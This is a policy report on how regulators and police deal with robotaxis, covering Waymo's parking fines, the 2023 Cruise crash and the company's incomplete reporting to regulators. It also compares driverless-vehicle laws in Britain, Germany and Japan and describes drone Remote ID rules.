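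None of this was available when Austin's school district wrote to Waymo on November 20, 2025. The bill had taken effect on September 1, but companies did not have to comply until 90 days after the state's rules took effect, so Waymo had no authorisation to lose. State law also prevents cities and other local bodies from regulating how automated vehicles operate, so the district could ask Waymo to stay off the roads at school times but could not order it to.

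Arizona's safety powers look similarly narrow. The state's process for restricting an autonomous vehicle on safety grounds begins with evidence that it is "likely not in safe mechanical condition" (Justia, *28-9708. Enforcement*, 2025). This wording describes worn brakes better than it describes software that drives on when it should wait.

### Parking tickets as a test of deterrence

Waymo has received far more parking tickets than any other kind, so parking tickets offer the best test of whether small fines deter a large company. Gazetteer SF, a local news site, obtained the San Francisco data. Its *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports 8,309 tickets and $957,008 in fines. The count includes 4,131 tickets from 2026 up to July 19, but the fines run only to July 17, so the average of $115 per ticket may be slightly too low.

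Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area in August 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. If the fleet averaged 1,000 cars, the parking fines were about $1.70 per car per day. For a taxi taking a hypothetical $200 a day in fares, that is less than 1%.

The fines have not visibly reduced the violations. Waymo received about 11 tickets a day in 2025 and nearly 21 a day in the first half of 2026, a rise of about 80%, while its Bay Area fleet grew by roughly half in the year to summer 2026. The periods do not match exactly and the cars may have become busier, but there is no sign that each car committed fewer parking violations. The tickets, which averaged $110 in 2024, also did not become much more expensive as their number grew.

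Two addresses account for more than a ninth of the tickets. Herger found that the city had issued 577 at one near Fisherman's Wharf and 369 at another two blocks away. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it was learning from its cars' mistakes, but the company controls every car's map and could surely have learned about these two addresses before its cars had received 900 tickets there.

Waymo may have decided that stopping in restricted zones is worth the fines. The company says most of its violations happen when it drops off a passenger, according to The Washington Times (2025). A car will use a restricted zone if the only alternative is a busy road or a place far from the passenger's destination. Herger also defends the cars, arguing that San Francisco has too few legal places for any taxi to stop. That complaint is reasonable, and letting a passenger out into fast traffic would be worse. But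 the most common violation, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in transit zones, where a stationary taxi can inconvenience a busload of people. The measured harm is small so far. In 2024, Waymo's illegal parking and its collisions with transit vehicles delayed the city's transit service by a little over two hours in total.

Austin has the same pattern on a smaller scale. Waymo received 83 parking tickets there between 2024 and July 2026, totalling $9,325, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*. Of these, 64 were for stopping in tow-away zones. The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* interprets this as a sign of a system-level bug, but it could equally be the drop-off policy working as Waymo intended. A Waymo spokesperson said the company did not expect different treatment over tickets, and by mid-July it had paid $7,433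 of the total. When one of its cars stopped partly across an active railway crossing in January 2025, the police had it towed, which cleared the crossing as a ticket could not have.

Waymo has paid over 130 times as much in fines for parking in San Francisco as it had for passing school buses in Austin by January 2026, but it rushed out a correction for the buses. The size of the fines cannot explain this. Passing a stopped school bus could kill a child, led to two federal investigations and did nothing for Waymo's passengers. Stopping in a bus zone is convenient for passengers and carries a fine of about $115. A company will usually correct the first kind of violation once it knows about it, and a ticket can help it find out. Fines for the second kind are in effect a price, which Waymo seems willing to pay.

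Cities could raise fines for fleets without punishing ordinary drivers. Suppose San Francisco charged $115 for an owner's first ticket at an address and $50 more for each ticket there than for the one before. A resident with a single ticket would pay the same as now, and Waymo's tenth would cost $565. The 577 tickets near Fisherman's Wharf would have cost about $8.4 million instead of roughly $66,000, and Waymo would probably have dropped its passengers off elsewhere.

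## The 2023 Cruise crash and a company's control of the evidence

Austin's school district had its own video of the Waymo cars that passed its buses, but after a crash the best footage is usually recorded by the driverless car, and the company decides who sees it first. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. The California DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

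The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) released with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Their clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report omits GM's internal discussions.

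### Why the car moved again

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a woman was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street against the signal when a Nissan hit her at nearly 22 mph. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had braked by the time she landed. It began to brake half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

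Cruise later wrote that its car "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent wrote, a little more cautiously, that the collision may not have been avoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But it found that Cruise's software had not accounted for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her, and it counted this as a contributing factor.

The car ran over the woman, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove on for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with her underneath. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

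Cruise's software selected its response to a collision partly by which side of the car had been hit. A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have triggered an emergency stop, whereas after a side collision the car pulled over in the outermost lane to get clear of traffic. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car instead of in front of it, and classified the frontal collision as a side one.

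A second error, in the car's map, made this worse. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Cruise had programmed its cars to keep driving for up to 100 feet or a full block while they looked for one. This car stopped sooner only because, with the woman caught beneath it, a rear wheel was turning differently from the others and the software treated the difference as a fault.

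The Cruise car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, which would have been sensible if another car had clipped its side. On November 2, Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and said its new software would have kept the car still.

### What officials learned, hour by hour

Some evidence of the dragging was visible to the first police officers at the scene. A Cruise contractor who took photographs there saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. But the 14-second video that Cruise gave the police did not show the car moving again. Cruise provided it in exchange for permission to take away the car, which the police could otherwise have impounded. By the next morning, according to Cruise's meeting agenda, a police official had described the company's involvement as "secondary or incidental".

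Cruise learned about the dragging overnight. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, its director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car had driven on after the collision. At 6:28 a.m. staff received a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. More than 100 employees had heard about it before Cruise began briefing officials that day, including those at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services in driverless cars.

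| Time on October 3 | Officials | What Cruise showed or told them | Whether they learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Mayor's office | The 45-second video, with connection problems | Unclear; a Cruise employee said the mayor's adviser noticed the car move again |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | A video that cut out or stopped after the impact | Not at the meeting; Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. |
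| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and highway patrol | Disputed | No |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC | A phone call about the crash | No; Cruise sent the video on October 19 |
| 3:30 p.m. | City police, fire and transport officials | The full video, as many as six times | Yes |

Cruise's staff did not bring up the dragging themselves at any of these briefings. They planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. This worked only at the last meeting, 18 hours after the crash. The video played properly, an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was.

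The NHTSA briefing is the hardest to defend. Notes from Cruise's preparation show that its deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, considered the movement the "biggest issue", and the team had an answer ready. Wood's home internet connection failed during the video, and at least two participants said he also paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Some recalled him telling NHTSA that the last thing anyone would want was to move with a pedestrian underneath, while another recalled a NHTSA official saying it first. Nobody from Cruise told NHTSA that the car had done this.

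The DMV and Cruise still disagree about what Cruise showed at the next meeting. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any later movement. Several Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that the DMV had seen the whole video at least once, despite glitches, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. The lawyers thought that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but that the DMV may well have missed the dragging. Both accounts could be honest, because if the full video had frozen at the first stop, it would have looked as the DMV described. Cruise accepts that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Employees who had not been at the meeting later recalled hearing that a colleague felt lucky the DMV hadn't noticed it.

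There is a similar dispute over the phone call. Jose Alvarado of Cruise said that he offered to show the video to the CPUC's analyst, Ashlyn Kong, and that Kong declined. Kong denied this in a sworn declaration to the CPUC. Internal Cruise messages sent before the CPUC opened its case support Alvarado's account, though they come from him and a colleague.

The DMV asked Cruise for the footage on October 10, after another agency, which the DMV's order does not name, told it about the car's movement. On October 13 Cruise first showed the DMV a nine-minute video that left out footage from the low front cameras, which showed the impact most clearly. The DMV insisted on the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

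The delay mattered because Cruise's cars still had the fault. On October 3 its engineers had asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. The DMV could not question that decision because it did not know that Cruise had a decision to make. Even if Cruise had briefed the DMV candidly, the cars might not have come off the road at once. NHTSA had the full video on the afternoon of October 3 but did not open an investigation until October 16.

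### Penalties for the driving and for the reporting

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Ground | What it punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 24, 2023 | Immediate suspension of the permits for commercial service and driverless testing | Unsafe performance, and failing to disclose the second movement | Driving and reporting |
| CPUC | June 20, 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days | Reporting |
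| NHTSA | September 26, 2024 | $1.5 million civil penalty | Incomplete crash reports | Reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | A false record given to NHTSA | Reporting |

The fines come to $2,112,500, all for reporting failures, so only the suspension punished the driving. The DMV suspended commercial service because it found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. For driverless testing, the California DMV (2023) found an immediate danger to people on the road and an omission that created an unreasonable risk. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The suspension also let officers at the roadside impound any car that Cruise ran under a suspended permit.

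There is a reasonable case for fining Cruise more heavily for its incomplete reporting than for the dragging itself. Cruise did not choose to drag anyone, but its staff could have described the dragging at any briefing. Large fines for every software error might also give companies another reason to hide errors. But it is uncomfortable that Cruise might have paid no fine for a car that dragged a badly injured woman if it had been more candid.

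The state fined Cruise only $112,500, less than an eighth of what San Francisco parking tickets have since cost Waymo. In December 2023 the CPUC ordered Cruise to answer allegations that it had provided incomplete information and made misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. At a hearing, the judge doubted that it should pay less than $112,500, and Cruise's president immediately raised the offer to that amount, according to Local News Matters. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the total was the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days. The commission approved it in June 2024 (Chiem, 2024, *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*).

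The commission itself had also allowed most of that delay. *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa* confirms that the commission requested information on October 5 and that Cruise responded on October 19, the deadline. Cruise was therefore penalised for failing to volunteer the facts on October 3, rather than for missing a deadline.

The two federal penalties arose from written reports. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A Cruise paralegal filed the first report on October 3 and left out the dragging, which he said he did not know about. He left it out of the ten-day report too, after misunderstanding a colleague's reply about updates. Cruise disclosed the dragging in its November 3 report, after GM had pressed it to do so.

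Under its agreement with NHTSA, Cruise paid $1.5 million and amended four crash reports. The agency announced the penalty on September 30 (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, the agreement also required Cruise to produce a plan for better reporting and to attend quarterly meetings for two years, with an optional third year.

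Prosecutors treated Cruise's first report as a crime. Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. The terms include a safety compliance programme and annual reports.

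That admission fits badly with Quinn Emanuel's earlier finding that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The lawyers' one good point was that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video 57 minutes before filing the report that left out the dragging, which makes an intent to hide it less likely. But sending the video does not excuse the false written account, and Cruise's own lawyers are not the best judges of its motives.

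### What a car must record and who can see it

When the Cruise crash happened, California already required autonomous cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and companies had to keep that data for three years. This would not have settled the dispute, because the California DMV defines the recorder by those 30 seconds and the dragging began almost two seconds after the car hit the woman. A recorder could meet the definition and miss the dragging. The 45-second video existed because Cruise's cars recorded more than the minimum.

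The DMV's newer powers to demand technical data and send a Preliminary Information Notice let it obtain more evidence. In the Cruise case, camera footage marked with what the software was tracking should have shown it losing track of the woman. But the DMV has to know what to ask for, and in 2023 it needed a tip to find out.

The DMV's letter of October 10, 2023 would make a good standard request. It asked for all nine camera views from 60 seconds before contact until the police told Cruise's remote staff to disable the car. If companies had to send that footage after every crash that injured someone, the DMV would get it without first having to suspect an omission. The DMV would still depend on the company to send an unedited copy.

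An officer at the scene still cannot see the car's data without the company's help, because only the DMV can demand the data. Impounding the car would protect the data but would not let the officer read it. Even Cruise, using its own equipment, took 44 minutes to extract the full video after the car returned to its depot, and staff didn't receive it for another four hours.

The officer can still photograph the road, look for other cameras, and compare where the car hit someone with where it stopped. A Cruise engineer noted that anyone could have worked out the second movement by comparing the car's earlier video with footage bystanders had posted online.

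The officer can also use the voice link to ask whether the car has moved since the collision. According to Cruise's later interview notes, one remote operator had seen and heard "the bumps" and another had seen the car already pulling over, although Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them. Cruise's remote staff were talking to first responders by 9:37 p.m., eight minutes after the crash. If an officer had asked then whether the car had moved, and the operator had answered fully, police might have learned about the dragging that night.

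## Responsible parties named in advance in Britain, Germany and Japan

After the Cruise crash, officials depended on the company to tell them what its car had done and which employees knew about it. Britain, Germany and Japan have passed laws that require someone to accept specific duties before a vehicle may drive without a driver. California partly does this through the manufacturer that holds the permit, and Arizona and Texas let police ticket a company, but the three national laws divide responsibility in more detail. Britain's law makes one company responsible for the vehicle and another for the journey. Germany's divides duties among the vehicle's manufacturer, its owner and a human technical supervisor. Japan's requires a permit holder to appoint a supervisor and answer to the police authorities for the whole service.

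### Britain's two responsible companies

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State, in practice the transport minister, may authorise a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test". It must be able to travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road in case they have to step in. The Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a vehicle can pass without eliminating that risk.

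Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which is generally responsible for making sure the vehicle keeps passing the test. The entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. It could be the carmaker or the company that wrote the software. A public register records its name.

A vehicle that travels with nobody ready to take the controls also needs a licensed no-user-in-charge operator, which has to detect and respond to problems during the journey. The self-driving entity is responsible if a taxi's software can't recognise a fire engine, while the operator is responsible if it leaves the taxi stuck in front of the fire engine for an hour. Nothing in the Act seems to prevent one company from taking both roles, as Waymo effectively does in America.

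A company can't avoid these requirements by not applying. The Act makes it a crime to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

Some authorised cars will have a person in the driving seat who could take control but doesn't have to watch the road. Under the Act, this person is called the user-in-charge and is not guilty of offences, such as speeding, that arise from the way the car drives itself.

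The car may ask the user-in-charge to take over by issuing a "transition demand", and must keep driving safely and legally while they get ready. Once the transition period ends, the immunity ends too, even if the person has not touched the wheel. The immunity also doesn't cover:

- where the person leaves the car parked
- unpaid tolls and charges
- driving outside the authorised places and conditions, if the person deliberately tampered with the car to make this possible or knew that someone else had

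The user-in-charge is still the driver for most other purposes, and must be fit and qualified to drive. A passenger in a vehicle with no user-in-charge has no such duties.

These rules would settle most of the Level 3 disputes that California and Texas leave open. But anyone who claims the immunity in court has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had run out. The best proof is in the car's data, which the company is likely to hold, so a private driver would depend on the company for evidence.

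### Notices, fines and seizure

A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge with a person in control. The government can then issue three kinds of notice to the self-driving entity, without having to prove state of mind.

| Notice | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Compliance notice | Take specified steps by a deadline to make similar infractions less likely |
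| Redress notice | Put right or compensate for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users |
| Monetary penalty notice | Pay a fine, up to a maximum that regulations must set |

The compliance notice does roughly what California's abandoned 60-day repair duty would have done, without waiting for a conviction. If the company ignores the notice, the government can fine it and add a further sum for every day the failure continues. The maximum fine may depend on turnover. For example, a hypothetical cap of 0.1% would allow a fine of £1 million against a company with a turnover of £1 billion. Linking the maximum to turnover could matter a good deal, since $115 parking tickets seem to have little effect on Waymo.

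The government can also change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A single traffic infraction is enough, and officials can suspend it temporarily on suspicion while they investigate. This test is far easier to meet than the one in Texas. The British power is so wide that the government could not use it every time it was entitled to, so companies still have to guess how many infractions will lead it to act. They do have a right of appeal under the Act, though.

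The penalties for hiding information are much harsher than those for bad driving. A company commits a crime if it gives the government misleading safety information or fails to provide safety information when required. Individuals who share in the offence face up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have warned of a particular danger and that danger then kills or seriously injures someone. In Britain, managers who consented to a report like the one for which Cruise paid a criminal fine could face prison.

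Officials can also demand interviews with anyone who does or has done paid work for the company, even if the person has no other connection with Britain. This would cover remote assistants in the Philippines, although the company only has to take reasonable steps to make them attend.

The Act gives police fewer new powers than it gives the minister. An officer who could order a driver to stop may give the same order to the vehicle, using any signal that its equipment could reasonably be expected to receive and react to. Failure to stop counts as an infraction. This makes the company responsible for ensuring that its vehicles recognise police signals, although it may lead to arguments about which hand signals a car could "reasonably" be expected to follow.

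A police officer or government vehicle examiner may also seize a vehicle after a suspected infraction to identify the self-driving entity or operator, or if necessary to prevent another infraction or remove a danger. Losing a vehicle for a day would probably cost an operator more than an ordinary traffic fine, but the officer would have to find a recovery truck and look after any passengers.

Finally, the Act creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, somewhat like America's NTSB. They can search premises, take equipment, require the police to share evidence and insist on interviewing a witness before the police do. Their reports can include findings from which a reader could infer blame, but must not give an opinion on it. Engineers may speak more freely to someone who isn't trying to punish their employer, and the minister can still use separate powers to penalise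 the company.

### How much of the British law works yet

Most of this did not apply in 2026. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, a July 28, 2026 summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reported that much of the framework still depended on further regulations.

| Part of the Act | Position |
|---|---|
| Tampering with self-driving equipment, and fitting unsuitable software | In force since January 1, 2026 |
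| Permits for automated passenger services | Mostly in force since May 15, 2026 |
| Civil sanctions against holders of those permits | Left out of the May commencement |
| Ban on misleading use of words such as "self-driving" | Regulations take effect on January 7, 2027 |
| Authorisation, operator licensing, enforcement and incident investigation | Still awaiting regulations in late July 2026 |

Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* is the source for the first row, and its *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* is the source for the omission in the third row.

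The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and the statement requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The public consultation on the draft ran until September 9, 2026. Until authorisation starts, there can be no self-driving entity to fine or user-in-charge to protect. The police power to seize vehicles needs separate regulations.

Companies can already apply for a passenger permit, which allows trials without a driver. But the part of the Act that would let officials fine a permit holder for breaking the permit's conditions did not come into force when the permit scheme did. For now, the main penalty a permit holder risks is losing the permit, as in California.

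London's first robotaxi service avoided the new permit. Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began carrying paying passengers there on September 3, 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Transport for London, the city's transport authority, licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel and remains legally responsible even while the software drives. An officer who sees one of these cars run a red light can stop it and deal with the driver in the usual way.

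A driverless permit for a taxi service in London needs Transport for London's consent. If the authority doesn't answer a request within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the Act treats it as having consented. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) urged the authority to insist on clear plans for dealing with emergency services, after the committee heard evidence of "disjointed interactions" between them and driverless vehicles. This is good advice, because the Act contains nothing like California's 30-second telephone line. The government must consult emergency services before it grants a permit, but how they would reach the operator depends on regulations and permit conditions.

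### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany legislated three years earlier, in 2021. In its explanation of the bill, published by the Bundestag (parliament), the government said it wanted to move driverless vehicles from trials to regular operation, starting in defined areas. The amended Road Traffic Act allows a vehicle to drive without a driver in a specific, approved area of public road. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and an authority under state law approves the area.

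Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor. According to the official text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the German justice ministry, this must be a natural person, so the owner cannot name a company or a control room. The supervisor can switch off the vehicle's autonomous function while it is operating and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes.

The second power, which is more unusual, applies when a vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law. Section 1e of the Act, quoted in a presentation by Fischer (2025) of the German Aerospace Center, requires the vehicle first to bring itself to a minimal risk condition and then to suggest possible manoeuvres to the supervisor. For example, if a delivery van is blocking a lane next to a solid white line, the shuttle stops behind the van, proposes crossing the line and sends the supervisor data about the scene. The supervisor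 then decides whether to allow the manoeuvre. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has approved it.

Waymo leaves this decision to its software, but in Germany a person has to make it each time, so the police have someone to ask about it. The shuttle also has to wait in the road until the supervisor answers. In a city with many badly parked vans, these delays could cause a traffic jam if one supervisor is responsible for many vehicles.

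The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. Besides judging manoeuvres, they must switch off the autonomous function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, act on its warnings about its own condition, and contact the passengers if it stops in a minimal risk condition.

The owner must maintain the vehicle and make sure someone carries out the supervisor's tasks. The owner is also responsible for following traffic rules unrelated to driving, such as those on securing a load. The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks, protect its electronics and radio link against attack, and train the people who will operate it. If someone tampers with the vehicle, the manufacturer must tell the authorities and take action.

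The Bundesministerium der Justiz's ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets detailed rules for approval and operation. Legislators last amended it in May 2026. The original version required the owner to check each vehicle every day and inspect it fully every 90 days. It also required supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree.

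These precautions are sensible for a few shuttles but expensive for a fleet of thousands. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom called the ordinance a milestone but complained that the move from trials to regular operation had stalled while other countries were moving much faster. Bitkom isn't neutral, since its members want lighter rules. Still, if few vehicles are in regular operation, German police have had few chances to learn whether a technical supervisor makes their work easier.

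### Japan's permit holder and supervisor

Japan's amended Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services since April 1, 2023. It calls Level 4 driverless operation "specified automated operation" and excludes it from the legal meaning of driving. The supervisor of a driverless bus is therefore not its driver and doesn't need a driving licence.

Anyone who wants to run such a service needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The application includes a plan of the vehicles, routes, times and staff, and the commission asks the local mayor for an opinion before it decides. So police authorities know who runs the service, and where, before the first journey. In California and Texas, a motor vehicle department issues the permit, and the local police may have no say in it.

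The permit holder must appoint a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or works from a remote monitoring centre. A remote supervisor has to check that the monitoring equipment is working and end the automated operation if it isn't. One supervisor can look after several vehicles.

The supervisor's most important duties apply when something goes wrong. If a police officer gives directions to a stopped vehicle, or an emergency vehicle needs to pass it, the supervisor must respond, for example by having it moved. After an accident, a remote supervisor must alert the fire service, report to the police and send staff to the scene. The permit holder must also appoint those staff in advance. San Francisco's firefighters, who have had long waits for companies' field staff, would probably welcome a similar rule, although a duty to send staff doesn't guarantee that they will arrive quickly.

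In Japan, the public safety commission can instruct a permit holder to correct a violation, suspend the permit for up to six months or revoke it. The chief of the local police station can also suspend a permit provisionally for up to 30 days while the commission considers the case, which puts the decision closer to the officers who saw what happened. No police chief in California could have suspended Waymo's freeway service this way in November 2026.

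The provisional suspension stops the whole service, so a village whose only bus is driverless could lose it for a month. Suspension is easier to justify for a local shuttle than for a taxi company with thousands of cars, where one police station's decision would affect people far outside its district.

### A shuttle passes a red light

Suppose a driverless shuttle carrying four passengers runs a red light in front of a police officer. Nobody is hurt. The software misread the signal, and no employee took part in the decision.

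In Britain, assuming that the whole Act is in force, the officer signals the shuttle to stop and contacts the licensed operator. The officer can't fine anyone, but can seize the shuttle if it seems likely to run another red light. The police report the incident to the government, as regulations may require. Officials then decide whether to send the self-driving entity a compliance notice, a fine or both. They have to prove only that the shuttle did something that would have been an offence if a person had been driving, not that the entity was careless.

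In Germany, the officer can trace the owner from the number plate and reach the technical supervisor through the owner. The supervisor can deactivate the shuttle so that it stays where it is. But the usual fine for passing a red light applies to drivers, and the shuttle had no driver, nor had the supervisor approved the manoeuvre. The authorities could fine the owner, supervisor or manufacturer for neglecting their own duties, but a software error doesn't prove that any of them did. The most likely consequence is a review of the vehicle's approval or operating area, quite possibly without a fine.

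In Japan, the officer deals with the supervisor, who must respond once the shuttle has stopped. There is no driver to fine either. The public safety commission can instruct the permit holder to correct the fault, and can suspend the permit if the problem is serious. The local police chief might consider a provisional suspension, but running one red light without an accident would be a weak case for it.

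Suppose instead that the signal is stuck on red. The shuttle stops and asks for help, and a remote employee who hasn't noticed a cyclist tells it to proceed. The cyclist has to brake hard. This time a person makes the mistake, and the three laws differ more.

| | Britain, with the Act fully in force | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the officer contacts | Licensed operator | Technical supervisor, through the owner | Permit holder's supervisor |
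| Who answers for the software's mistake | Self-driving entity | Nobody automatically; the authorities can review the approvals | Permit holder |
| Who answers for the employee's mistake | Operator, if it broke its licensing requirements | Technical supervisor, if careless, and the owner if it neglected its own duties | Mainly the permit holder |
| Who can take the service off the road | Secretary of State | Federal or state approval authority | Public safety commission, or the police chief provisionally |

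In Britain, the self-driving entity escapes penalties for an infraction only if the infraction was "wholly caused" by the operator's failure to meet its requirements. If the software had also sent the employee a poor picture of the junction, the government could still pursue the entity. This is a good rule because it stops the two companies from avoiding a penalty by blaming each other.

### Whether the supervisor takes the blame

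A named supervisor is convenient for the police, but may also make it too easy for the company and the authorities to blame that person if something goes wrong. Other people write the software, choose the cameras and decide how many vehicles one supervisor must look after.

In Austin, a Waymo's software left a decision to a remote assistant by asking a single yes-or-no question, and the assistant's wrong answer sent the car past a school bus. A law that fined only the assistant, who would have been easy to blame, would give the company little reason to improve the question.

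Britain avoids most of the problem because it doesn't name any individual as responsible for the driving. Regulations can require each company to nominate a person who is responsible for the information it gives the government. If the company commits an offence by providing false information or withholding it, the nominee commits the offence too. Nominees must have agreed to the role and have a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. The company has a similar defence, but courts must disregard it when deciding whether the nominee is guilty. A careless nominee could therefore be convicted even if the company is acquitted because it took precautions. That seems fair if the nominee controlled the information, but much less so if the company picked a junior employee whom its engineers could ignore. Senior managers are liable only if they consented to the offence or connived in it, which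 prosecutors will find harder to prove.

Germany keeps the supervisor's duties narrow. The supervisor must react to what the vehicle reports, but isn't expected to notice a red light the vehicle has missed. According to a Bundestag research paper, the vehicle's owner is strictly liable for injuries and damage, so a victim can claim without showing that anybody was at fault. The owner's insurance must also cover the supervisor. This gives victims little reason to seek money from the supervisor, but it doesn't protect a supervisor from prosecution if a careless approval injures someone.

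The German supervisor is the most exposed of the three, because the law makes this person responsible for approving manoeuvres that would otherwise be illegal. The supervisor has to decide from data the vehicle has selected, perhaps while other vehicles are waiting. They can refuse whenever the situation is unclear, and a cautious supervisor would do so often, but an employer that wants its shuttles to keep moving may dislike this. Courts should interpret the owner's duty to ensure that the supervisor's tasks are carried out as including a duty to provide enough supervisors.

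In Japan, the supervisor's role is to deal with the consequences of a failure. A supervisor who ignores an accident can face personal penalties, but the permit holder answers for how the vehicle drove. This division is probably the fairest for the supervisor, since anyone can telephone the fire service but very few people could correct a perception error remotely. It also gives the officer at the roadside someone to speak to who need not be the defendant.

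In all three countries, a supervisor or nominee accused of a mistake will need records of what information the system sent them and when. Germany requires the owner to store data when a supervisor intervenes, including the time of each approved manoeuvre. These records could show, for example, that the supervisor never saw a cyclist because the vehicle never sent the right image. But the owner who keeps the records is usually the supervisor's employer and may prefer a different explanation.

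## Drones and driverless trucks that identify themselves to officers

A Japanese police officer dealing with a driverless bus can find out who runs it, because the commission that oversees the local police issued the permit. An American officer watching a drone over a stadium has no such permit record, and cannot read a number on a drone the size of a dinner plate 200 feet up. Federal regulators therefore make most drones transmit their identity by radio. Truck inspectors have also designed a radio message for driverless trucks, but mainly to show officers that a truck is fit to be on the road.

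### What a drone broadcasts

The drone rule is called Remote ID, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces it. It covers every drone that weighs more than 249 grams or flies under Part 107, the rules for small commercial drones, according to FAA's *FSLTT Law Enforcement DiSCVR API Application Process*, a leaflet for police. The Code of Federal Regulations lists what a drone with built-in equipment must send:

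- its serial number, or a session ID in place of it
- its own latitude, longitude, altitude and velocity
- the latitude, longitude and altitude of the control station
- the time, and whether the drone is in an emergency

The drone must send all this at least once a second, so at 30 mph it travels up to 44 feet between messages. The reported positions must be within 100 feet of the true ones 95% of the time, and the control station's position must match that of the person flying the drone. An officer therefore has to search a circle with a 100-foot radius, which is slightly bigger than half an American football field. That is probably good enough to find somebody holding a controller in a park, but much less useful outside a block of flats.

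Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module instead. The module sends the take-off point rather than the control station's position, so the pilot may have walked away from the reported location. They can't go far, because the rules require them to keep the drone in sight.

A drone with built-in identification equipment must be unable to take off unless it is broadcasting. If the broadcast stops in the air, the pilot must land as soon as practicable, according to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. The rule doesn't require the drone to land itself. An add-on broadcast module doesn't have to prevent take-off, so the pilot has to check before the flight that it works.

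### From a serial number to a name

According to an FAA (2021) privacy assessment, owners give the agency a drone's serial number when they register it. The registration certificate must include this number, which then identifies an owner in the registry, much as a car's number plate does. The owner may have lent the drone to someone else, but the broadcast also shows roughly where the pilot is.

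Anyone nearby can receive the broadcast. The regulations require an open format and radio frequencies that work with personal wireless devices, so a phone with a suitable app may be enough. A neighbour annoyed by a drone could use the broadcast to find the pilot, even one flying legally. The neighbour would see a serial number but no name, because only authorised agencies can access the FAA's registry.

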